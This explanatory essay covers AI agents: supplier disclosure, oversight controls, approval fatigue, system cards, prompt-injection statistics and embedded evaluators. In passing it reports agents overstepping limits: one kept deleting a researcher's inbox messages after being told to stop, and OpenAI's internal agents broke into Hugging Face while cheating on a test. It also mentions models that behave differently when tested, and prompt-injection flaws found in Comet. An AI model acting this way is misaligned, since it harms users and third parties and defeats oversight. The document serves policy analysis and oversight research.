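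People have long dealt with other people's secretaries, brokers and automatic scripts without expecting, for example, a secretary's employment agency to publish a safety report. Much agent use also affects nobody but the user. The most common task in the Comet data was help with exercises, at 9% of agentic queries, followed closely by summarising research. Growth in agent use therefore overstates the growth in agents' effects on other people.

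An agent's model can make the same mistake for every customer on the same day, whereas a careless secretary causes trouble for only one office. Most agents also depend on the same few models, and Chan and colleagues warn that agents with a common component can have common weaknesses. They compare the possible feedback between agents to the automated trading in the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered within minutes. A business that buys its email assistant, browser agent and customer-service agent from three companies may think it has spread its risk when all three depend on one model. Growth strengthens the case for disclosure most clearly because, as more products use the same models, a flaw in one of them reaches more people who have never heard of its developer.

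### What the supplier knows

The supplier has test results, reports of past failures and, by default, the inputs and outputs of every run. The public has much less information. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index, a far higher share than in the index as a whole.

The best defense of the suppliers is that they do not fully know the risks either. Researchers are only beginning to understand how language models work inside, and Kolt expects agents to do things their developers did not foresee. Some suppliers also promise business customers that they will keep no logs. When people download a model and run it at home, no supplier monitors how they use it.

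Despite these limits, suppliers could still share most of the useful information. OpenAI can report whether its agent needs approval to submit a form, even if it has no theory of how the model works. A company that has never tested its agent against planted instructions can disclose that, and a customer would want to know. Where a contract forbids stored logs, monitoring software can still count blocked actions without keeping the conversations. Agents that people run at home remain a gap in oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help oversee large deployments of such agents, but that does little about a single agent on a laptop.

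The more an agent is used, the more its supplier can learn about it that outsiders cannot, because each run gives the supplier evidence that they do not have. Suppose an agent sends one in every thousand payments to the wrong person. A customer would need to watch about 3,000 payments to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A supplier that handles a million payments would have about a thousand such errors to study, if it looked for them.

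### Whether people could find out for themselves

A large customer has other ways to learn about an agent. It can run its own trials, send the supplier a questionnaire, demand audit rights and choose another supplier if the answers are poor. A bank with ten thousand staff can probably get a meeting with its supplier's security team without a law requiring it. On this view, the market will produce as much disclosure as customers are willing to pay for.

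This works for some customers, and wider use of agents may help them, since a supplier that has answered the same questions for fifty banks can answer them for another with little extra work. It works less well for a small firm or a person with a $20 subscription, who must accept standard terms. It also reaches only the customer's direct supplier. The office manager's employer has a contract with the agent developer but usually none with the model developer, and the agent developer may know little about how the model was tested.

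The shop has no contract with either supplier. Large sites can still bargain, because they can threaten to block the agent. Yang and colleagues found that the five most-used sites accounted for 97% of agentic queries about videos, so a few video companies could negotiate terms for almost all that traffic. The top five sites accounted for only 35% of queries about shopping for services and 28% of those about managing accounts. Most of the rest go to sites that each see a small part of the agent's activity and have little to bargain with, and an individual who receives an agent's email has no bargaining power.

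Asking the developers directly has not worked very well either. When Staufer and colleagues asked them to check their index entries, more than three-quarters did not respond, even though the request came from academics with a public platform and a specific list of questions.

### Whether liability would be enough

Courts could make disclosure less necessary by making suppliers pay for all the harm their agents cause. Suppliers would then have a reason to prevent that harm, whether or not anyone else understood the product. Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's mistake, and no special disclosure law was involved.

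Moffatt knew which company's chatbot had misled him and what it had told him, but a shop that receives false returns from an agent may know only the customer's name. To sue a supplier, the shop would have to find out that software sent the request, which company's software it was, and what went wrong. Several companies may have contributed, and each can blame the others. Kolt calls this the "many hands" problem. He also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver on a perverse effect of ordinary agency law: because a principal's liability depends on control, companies could reduce their liability by controlling their agents less.

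Kolt would instead divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to put it right. To apply that rule, a court would need to know who had seen the safety tests and who could have changed the agent's design. The law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits software that behaves unpredictably. A record of past failures would make it easier to show that a supplier should have foreseen a later one.

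A court can order a supplier to hand over documents once a case has begun, but few people will start one over a sum as small as Moffatt's. Liability is therefore a good substitute for disclosure when a wealthy victim suffers a large loss and can tell who caused it, but not when an agent does a little harm to a great many people, which becomes more likely as the use of agents grows. Liability can also work against disclosure, because a supplier that expects each published failure to bring a lawsuit has a reason to record fewer failures.

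### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Disclosure can also cause harm. Competitors could copy a published design, and attackers could use a detailed account of a weakness before the supplier fixes it. The most serious harm may be to users, because an agent's log can contain their emails, purchases, health questions and bank balance. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that information about agents might be "tantamount to information about the users", and that governments or suppliers could abuse it for surveillance. Agents' activity would be easier to monitor than the same activity by people using their own computers, because so much of it passes through a few companies' servers.

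The trade-secret objection is strongest for training data and model design. Kolt notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta keep their leading models' training data secret. Most people affected by an agent have no use for this information. The shop wants to know whether a person approved the return, and the user wants to know whether the agent can spend money without asking. A competitor could learn both by briefly trying the product.

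A supplier can often publish how large a security problem is without revealing how to exploit it. For example, it could report that planted text misled the agent in 4% of tests but withhold the text that worked. This is harder when the weakness is in the product's design, because an honest description may be enough for an attacker to find it.

The usage studies suggest that suppliers can publish useful findings while protecting users' privacy. At Perplexity, automatic classifiers sorted queries by subject, and Yang and colleagues published only totals and shares. The Codex study also used classifiers so that its researchers did not have to read users' messages. These protections reduce accuracy. Perplexity's classifier agreed with a checked sample on the subject of a query 89% of the time, and the exclusions that protected users also removed groups that may behave differently. Both suppliers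 also chose which questions to answer, so their studies do not show that suppliers will publish embarrassing results.

### Disclosure in tiers

Many of these drawbacks depend on who receives the information. Chan and colleagues propose varying how detailed the records are and how many each reader can see. Records can be totals, individual entries without names, or entries that identify the user. A reader might see all of them, only those that match an approved search, or only particular records after giving a compelling reason. Each reader should get only as much information as a legitimate purpose requires.

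Applied to suppliers, the same idea gives three tiers. The examples in the table are for the agent that returned the printer.

| Who receives the information | In what form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Settings, test results and totals | Whether the agent can submit a return without asking; which model it uses; how often planted text misled it in tests |
| The customer | Records of its own runs, with warnings about known weaknesses | Every action the agent took for the office manager; a fault in the email connector and how to switch the connector off |
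| A regulator, in confidence | Technical detail and identifiable records, for a stated need | The wording of an attack that still works; logs from several customers showing the same false returns |

Financial regulation offers a precedent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US derivatives markets, collects identifying information about traders whose dealings exceed a threshold, so that it can add up each trader's activity across several accounts and brokers. No single broker could do this, just as no single shop could see that an agent was making the same mistake at a hundred others.

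The arrangement is weakest for the people the argument began with, third parties who did not choose the agent, because they get only the public tier. A regulator could partly make up for this by acting on their complaints. In an example from Chan and colleagues, people report an agent that is running financial scams, and the regulator uses the agent's identifier to trace the company that operates it, then asks the company to investigate or shut it down. The regulator would need the staff and legal power to do this. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that public agencies start working with agent developers early to understand how agents behave before problems become widespread. Confidential reports also require the public to trust a regulator whose evidence it cannot see, which is a reason to keep as much as possible in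 the public tier.

### Gamed measures and fixed costs

Suppliers may change what they publish without changing the product. Kolt uses Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to explain why AI systems that pursue a score can go wrong. Companies respond to scores too. If suppliers had to publish the share of actions that users approve, a supplier could raise its figure by asking for approval of every trivial click, and users would soon stop reading the requests.

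The risk that suppliers will game a measure is a good argument against relying on one headline number, but a weaker one against disclosure in general. "The agent cannot pay without the user's confirmation" describes a setting that anyone can check, so suppliers have little room to game it. An outside body can make test scores harder to game by changing the tests or running them itself. Even a partly gamed measure may be more useful than none, provided readers know how the supplier produced it.

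Cost is a separate concern, because a thorough safety report takes about the same work for an agent with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. A uniform duty therefore burdens small companies most and could help large ones keep their lead, which would be a bad side effect when most agents already run on three model families. Chan and colleagues suggest that the amount of information should rise with the risk of the activity. A developer whose agent only schedules meetings would then report less than one whose agent trades shares, regardless of company size. Small developers could also reuse the model developer's test results, though they would still need to describe the tools and permissions they had added. The cost per user falls as an agent gains users, so this objection weakens for successful products but still applies to new ones.

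Exempting companies purely because they are small would be a mistake, because a small company's agent can empty a bank account as easily as a large company's. Kolt describes a similar danger in liability law. If courts held specialised agents to a higher standard, large developers might avoid making them, leaving that work to companies with fewer resources to make them safe.

### Knowing and being able to act

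Even accurate and cheap disclosure may change nothing. Kolt writes that monitoring "identifies problems" but "does not penalize or prevent them", and the same is true of a published report. Few people read the terms of the software they use, and those who do may find that every alternative runs on the same model. More disclosure might make things worse if suppliers treat a warning deep in a long document as permission to sell a risky product.

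A report can help people who never read it. A journalist, an insurer or a consumer organisation can read it on behalf of thousands of people, and when a large customer insists on a change, small customers often get it too. But someone must be able to act on what the report says. A shop that learns an agent submits returns without human approval can ask for a confirmation email before it sends a refund. An employer that learns of a fault in a connector can switch the connector off. A notice that the office manager's agent may place orders without asking is useful to her only if the product also lets her require approval or stop the order before the shop dispatches it.

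## Oversight: what people can see, approve and stop

Oversight is the ability to see what an agent does and to approve, correct or stop it. Disclosure is what the supplier tells people, and a person can have either without the other. The office manager can press a stop button without knowing which company trained the model or whether anyone tested it. Her employer could read a detailed safety report on an agent that nobody in the office can stop. Oversight still needs some disclosure, because a person who presses "stop" needs to know whether that cancels an order the agent has already submitted.

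### Four forms of oversight

People can limit an agent's permissions, approve its actions before they happen, watch it work, or read its logs afterwards. Many products combine several of these.

Permission limits set in advance what the agent can access and do. Ordinary software enforces them, so they work even when nobody is watching. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow some commands, folders or websites, refuse others, and make the agent ask about the rest. A sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, confines the agent more strictly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

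A model may fail to follow a written instruction, so the instruction is not a permission limit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

When an action needs approval, the software holds the tool call until a person accepts or refuses it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two versions in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the person confirms the action, and in the other, the agent hands back control so the person can change the details or add information first. Approval can also cover a whole plan. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, lets users edit the plan before work starts and asks for approval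 again before any irreversible action.

In live monitoring, a person watches the agent's screen or a running list of its actions, and can pause the agent, correct it or take over. An action may take effect before the person reacts, so monitoring suits a long research task better than a payment.

Logs record what the agent did, sometimes with screenshots. Reading them later can't prevent a mistake, but it may reveal one in time to fix it, for example by returning a printer the agent ordered by mistake. This depends on the log being accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people were asked to order a pizza through Magentic-UI. In one run, the participant believed the agent had put three items in the cart, as the log indicated, but the cart held only two.

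### What products offered at the end of 2025

The AI Agent Index shows that suppliers provided these controls unevenly. Browser agents, mostly at autonomy levels L4 to L5, gave users fewer chances to step in than chat products, mostly at L1 to L3. Staufer and colleagues found five products, including Perplexity's Comet, in which users could not easily step in once a task had started. Two of the five were browser agents.

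| Control | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop, although the agent runs on its own | 4 |
| Detailed record of actions, with the model's visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without detailed tool records | 6 |
| "Watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |

The four products without a documented stop control were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. They may have had one that their public documents did not mention. Some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so an employer would have to halt its invoice agent to stop a faulty refund agent. Breeze required approval of actions by default, but customers could also set up agents that started automatically and ran in the background without approval.

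These entries describe products as they were at the end of 2025, and some have since changed. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval before each command or file change by default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous.

### How users behave as they gain experience

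Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of how people use such controls. It draws on sessions with Claude Code and on 998,481 tool calls that other companies' software made through Anthropic's programming interface.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the rate was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

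Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. The figures fit that account but do not establish it. The company acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings of the time pushed new users towards approval. The approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone with 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day, so these were unusually heavy users. When people interrupted, the most common reason was to supply technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). We can't tell from these reasons how often users caught something dangerous.

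In the data from other companies' software, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest (87%). Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower. But a customer may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test results before release. The sample counts calls, not agents, so one agent that edits files thousands of times outweighs many that each make a single payment.

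### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command.

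Each tester saw one dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automatic check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with fatigue, but it compares different people rather than tracking the same person over time.

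The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automatic check. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant requests lead people to click "OK". But he points out that the automatic check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its defences against prompt injection.

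Yan tested people outside the software industry on tasks closer to the office manager's. In an online simulation, participants supervised an assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the request. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones.

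Fatigue probably doesn't explain much of this, since there were only 18 requests. Some participants may have liked the extras. Most (88%) let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and without that item the approval rate falls to about 32%. Still, 12 of the 34 let it read their private messages, which the task didn't require. The simulation involved no real money or data, so people may be stricter with their own money and data.

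A request can also be too unclear for even an alert user to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

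### How many approvals a person can read in a day

Participants in Yan's simulation who had to allow or refuse every action spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. To review a purchase carefully, the office manager would have to open the product page, compare the product with what she asked for, and check the price and delivery address. If this takes her one minute, she can review 60 requests a day by setting aside an hour.

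An agent can easily produce more than that. According to a later usage study by Anthropic, Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, or four hours per working day. If an agent takes one action every 30 seconds over those four hours, it takes 480 actions a day.

| What the agent must ask about | Requests a day | At 8 seconds each | At 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 480 | 64 minutes | 8 hours |
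| One action in ten | 48 | 6 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Irreversible actions only, at 0.8% | About 4 | Half a minute | 4 minutes |

Carefully approving every action would take a full working day, twice as long as the agent worked. Most people would start reading faster or switch the requests off. The one-minute figure and the agent's pace are assumptions, and an agent that handles customer email will take irreversible actions far more often than 0.8% of the time. But even if one action in ten needed approval, one person could review those actions properly. Supervising five such agents would take that person four hours a day.

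### When approval becomes a formality

If people approve nearly everything, an approval step may do little except give the supplier or employer someone to blame. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that two suppliers, Perplexity and Anthropic, have named approval fatigue as a core weakness. Asking for approval less often, making actions reversible and narrowing permissions could make the problem less serious.

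Asking only about costly or irreversible steps gives people more time for each one, and may be safer than asking about everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 50 requests, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent the reviewer 72% of actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent all of them, 39% did. Because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, it shows how extra requests could do harm, but it would take a study of real reviewers to establish whether they do.

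Somebody also has to decide which actions should require approval. A second group in Yan's study used a model that let routine actions through and flagged the rest, including all seven that the user hadn't asked for. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Flagging the right actions therefore isn't enough if the approval request gives people no reason to refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

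Asking people to approve a plan may work better than asking them to approve each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about how to do the work rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. However, a plan can't cover what the agent hasn't yet discovered, such as a delivery charge that appears at checkout.

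A missed error does less harm if the action can be reversed. Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action, with an undo option afterwards. This would suit calendar changes, or deletions that go to a recycle bin first. Undoing an action doesn't help with privacy, because once an agent has read someone's messages, the supplier has received them. It can also cost third parties money. The office manager may get a full refund for the wrong printer, but the shop still has to unpack and restock it.

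Narrower permissions are the most dependable of the three, since they don't rely on anyone's attention. A card with a $300 limit prevents a $3,000 order whatever the office manager clicks. But it doesn't prevent the agent from buying an unsuitable printer for $250. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did more than anyone had asked. Users also loosen limits that get in their way. In its August article, Anthropic reported that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

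Standing rules help only if people are willing to commit to them. A third group in Yan's study could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other participants did. For many purposes, a firm "never" with a few exceptions would protect them better.

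### Watching and checking instead of approving

Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, and should ask whether people can monitor and intervene. The arithmetic above supports the argument against requiring approval for every action. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, and the evidence that people monitor well is mixed.

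The most encouraging result comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of web designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Human supervision of a browser agent helped people avoid these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight participants said they switched back and forth between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

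Checking finished work is hard as well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it but judged the answers no more accurately overall, and those who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right.

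Both studies were small, and neither included purchases or email. But they suggest that, to show its oversight works, a supplier would have to plant errors and count how many people catch them, as Anthropic's experiment did for approvals. Reporting that users feel in control or often open the log would not be enough.

### Supervising an agent like an employee

Firms already have ways of delegating work to people who make mistakes, and Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, propose adapting them to agents. A firm remains responsible for work it delegates to software, and the lawyers note that US financial regulators increasingly expect firms to guard against unauthorised actions, mishandled data and poor supervision. A firm should define what an agent is allowed to do separately from what it can access, and back those rules with technical limits. A clerk, for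 example, may be able to open every supplier's file but be authorised to pay only some suppliers.

The table applies their approach to the printer agent. Each control depends on facts that the employer must get from the supplier.

| Control | What the employer does | What it must learn from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Lets the agent buy equipment for up to $300 from approved shops | Whether software enforces the limit, or the model only has an instruction to respect it |
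| Approval | Names a manager who approves anything dearer | Which actions the agent can hold for approval, and the default settings |
| Supervision | Reads a sample of finished runs | What the log records, how long it lasts and whether the employer can export it |
| Testing | Runs realistic trials, including pages with planted instructions | Which tests the supplier has run and which weaknesses it knows about |
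| Correction | Restricts, suspends or withdraws the agent | Whether it can stop one agent alone, and what happens to actions already under way |

Overseeing an agent differs in some ways from overseeing an employee. Chandrasekhar and colleagues list retraining among the possible corrective measures, but an employer usually can't retrain a model that belongs to another company. It can only change the instructions and permissions, or complain to the supplier. The supplier can also replace the model overnight, leaving the employer with test results for a product it no longer uses. The employer therefore needs notice of changes, and whether it gets notice depends on its contract. One advantage over human staff is that the employer can test the same agent on the same difficult task a hundred times before giving it a company card.

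The people who supervise the agent need support as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the work, rotating them between tasks, and excluding anyone who benefits from an approval. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the orders an agent places should not approve them. Reviewers must also be able to refuse without penalty, as the adviser Dan Leiva argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. Few firms seem to have such arrangements. The same article cites a Deloitte report in which 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing agents.

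Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2*, a legal commentary, recommends random sampling and agreed rules for when to stop an agent, instead of memos telling staff to review carefully. Sampling works well for common errors. If an agent gets 5% of its tasks wrong and a supervisor checks 20 random tasks a day, the supervisor has a 64% chance of drawing a faulty task on the first day and a 99% chance within a working week. If the agent gets only one task in a thousand wrong, the chance over the same week is about 10%. For errors that rare, the employer still depends on the supplier's wider records.

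## What suppliers publish about their agents, and who checks it

An employer that wants to know how an agent fails across all the customers who use it will usually start with the system card, where a developer reports the tests and risks of a model or product. Developers publish most cards voluntarily, although state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover safety reporting by the largest developers.

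### What a system card covers

The card for ChatGPT agent gives an idea of what these cards usually contain. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI tested whether the agent followed the company's usage policies, gave in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safeguards), invented facts or treated groups of people unfairly. It also tested whether the agent could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and how well it could act on its own.

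Most cards describe a model rather than an agent, and the same model can behave very differently in different products. OpenAI notes that the setup around the model, which it calls the "harness", can change how the system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes.

A model's card is the same whichever agent uses the model, but the harm from a planted instruction depends on what the agent can do. Suppose a customer review contains such an instruction, and the model in the office manager's agent follows it. If the agent can only read web pages, the worst result is probably a bad recommendation. If it can submit forms, it might return a printer that works. If it also keeps notes between tasks, it might save the instruction and follow it again next week.

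Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators who read only the model's documentation may feel safer than they should. But a card documenting the whole agent is hard to write when several companies shape the product, as with HubSpot's Breeze agents. HubSpot could still test the agents with their default settings and with the widest permissions it offers, and publish which tools were enabled during the tests.

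### Safety information at the end of 2025

The AI Agent Index has eight safety fields for each product. The 135 without public information were spread unevenly, with the most gaps among business platforms:

| Type of product | Empty safety fields | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat products | 42 of 96 | 44% |

The developers of 25 of the 30 products disclosed no results from their own safety tests. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 products and could document such testing for only three (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). Nine products had published scores on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent does its job. A good capability score helps sell a product, but a supplier that publishes a failure rate may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing.

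Only four systems had a card written specifically for the agent: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One passage in the paper gives the number as two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code, but two other passages and the AI Agent Index website give four. According to the website, developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that operated at the highest levels of autonomy.

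Other kinds of safety document were more common. Half the products referred to a general safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and 18 had a bug bounty or another channel for reporting security flaws. A framework describes how a company intends to manage risk, but not how often its agent makes mistakes such as paying the wrong person.

### Claude Code, Comet and HubSpot Breeze

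Staufer and colleagues chose ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet and HubSpot's Breeze for detailed case studies. Claude Code is a useful comparison because it was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

| | Claude Code | Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card for the agent | Yes | None found | None found |
| Testing by outsiders | None documented | None found | A penetration test, without published methods or results |
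| Other safety documents | Information in every field | Research on defences against prompt injection | Certificates for data security and privacy |
| Incidents or reported security concerns | Yes | Yes | None listed |

Comet, Perplexity's browser, had the least human involvement of any agent in the Index, yet Perplexity published very little about its safety. The company had published research on reducing prompt injection, but not how it tested Comet or what the results were. In 2025, security researchers found several prompt-injection weaknesses in the browser, including one that let a specially written link extract data from services the user had connected.

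HubSpot's documents instead help an employer judge whether a stranger could steal its records. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a system. A SOC 2 report, one of the certificates HubSpot holds, gives an auditor's view of how a company protects its customers' data. Neither shows how often Breeze changes the wrong record by itself. Breeze works mainly inside a company's own databases and tools, so its mistakes are less likely to reach outsiders than those of a browser agent. HubSpot's approach may be adequate for a business that only wants customer notes kept up to date.

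Claude Code has a full set of entries, but it also appears on the Index's list of products with known incidents or security concerns, so it isn't necessarily the safest of the three. Popular products attract more researchers looking for flaws, and good documentation gives critics more to examine.

### What an empty field proves

An empty field in the Index means that the researchers looked for public information and didn't find any. They entered "none" when they could confirm that something did not exist. So an empty field for third-party testing does not prove that nobody tested the product. A supplier may have run tests and kept the results private, or shown them to large customers under a confidentiality agreement.

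Blank entries could have other innocent explanations. The team searched in English and Mandarin and may have missed documents in other languages. It also recorded information about the agent rather than the model it runs on, so an agent built on a thoroughly tested model could still have a blank entry. Only four developers sent substantive comments, so mistakes and omissions in the other developers' entries went uncorrected.

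A filled field can also mislead, because a confirmed "none" counts as information. Claude Code had information in every safety field, but it is not among the three products with documented third-party testing.

An empty field shows a gap in what the supplier discloses publicly. If seven researchers could not find a supplier's test results, a small business is unlikely to find them either. It can ask the supplier about the empty fields, and a refusal to answer would be more informative than the fields themselves.

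### Transparency about models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most detailed regular comparison of model developers, rates companies on 100 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The average score fell to 40, IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, according to a news site's summary, aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

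Some of that fall may come from changes to the index. The Stanford team made several indicators stricter and added companies it had not scored before, so the 2025 average is not directly comparable with earlier ones. The contributors also have ties to the industry they rate. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and that a colleague independently reviewed his work.

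IBM's result shows how little a buyer can learn about an agent from a score for models. IBM led this index, but its watsonx product was one of four in the AI Agent Index with no documented way to stop an agent that runs on its own. The two indexes cover different things, and the office manager's employer needs the information from both.

### How to read a prompt-injection figure

A system card might report that planted instructions misled a browser agent in 1% of attempts. Whether that rate is low depends on what the developer counted.

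An attempt might be one piece of text planted on one page, or testers might try 100 versions of the text in each situation and record a failure if any of them works. A 1% failure rate is far more impressive in the second test, because if each version had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of the 100 would succeed 63% of the time.

The reader also needs to know what the agent could do during the test and which defences were on. A developer might switch on every defence, including the classifiers that scan pages and the approval step before payments, or test the model alone. "Misled" might mean that the agent clicked a link, or that it sent someone the user's emails. The number of attempts also matters. One failure in 100 gives a rate of 1%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be above 5%.

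An agent that opens 200 pages every working day opens about 50,000 a year. If one page in 10,000 contains an instruction aimed at agents, the agent would encounter about five a year. With a 1% success rate per attack, it would have roughly a 5% chance of following at least one. A company with 1,000 such agents should expect about 50 successful attacks a year, and a supplier with a million users about 50,000.

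The share of pages with planted text is a guess, and probably the weakest part of the calculation. Attackers who find wording that works can also put it on thousands of pages, so a test with old attacks may understate the risk. A good card would therefore describe the attacks in general terms, give the number of attempts, and report separately how often the agent failed with and without each defence.

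### Testing by outsiders

Readers of a card also have to trust the company that ran the tests. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. The company may already be using the model internally, where it could do serious harm. Many risks depend as much on the company's controls and procedures as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research is itself an evaluator and stands to gain from wider access, but an event in July 2026 supports its argument.

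That month, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tests just before a public release could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Afterwards, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days there in total. They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, though they rated the agents' judgement well below that of human researchers.

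### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with some of the access to systems and people that the company's own researchers have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon promised "employee-like access" as well. The two companies have since carried out their pledges in different ways.

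Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help attackers or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

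Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy whose independence is open to question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they formed a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. In its announcement, Anthropic rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that this one client may not matter much to it, but it could still lose a valuable partner over a critical report.

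OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encourages models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.
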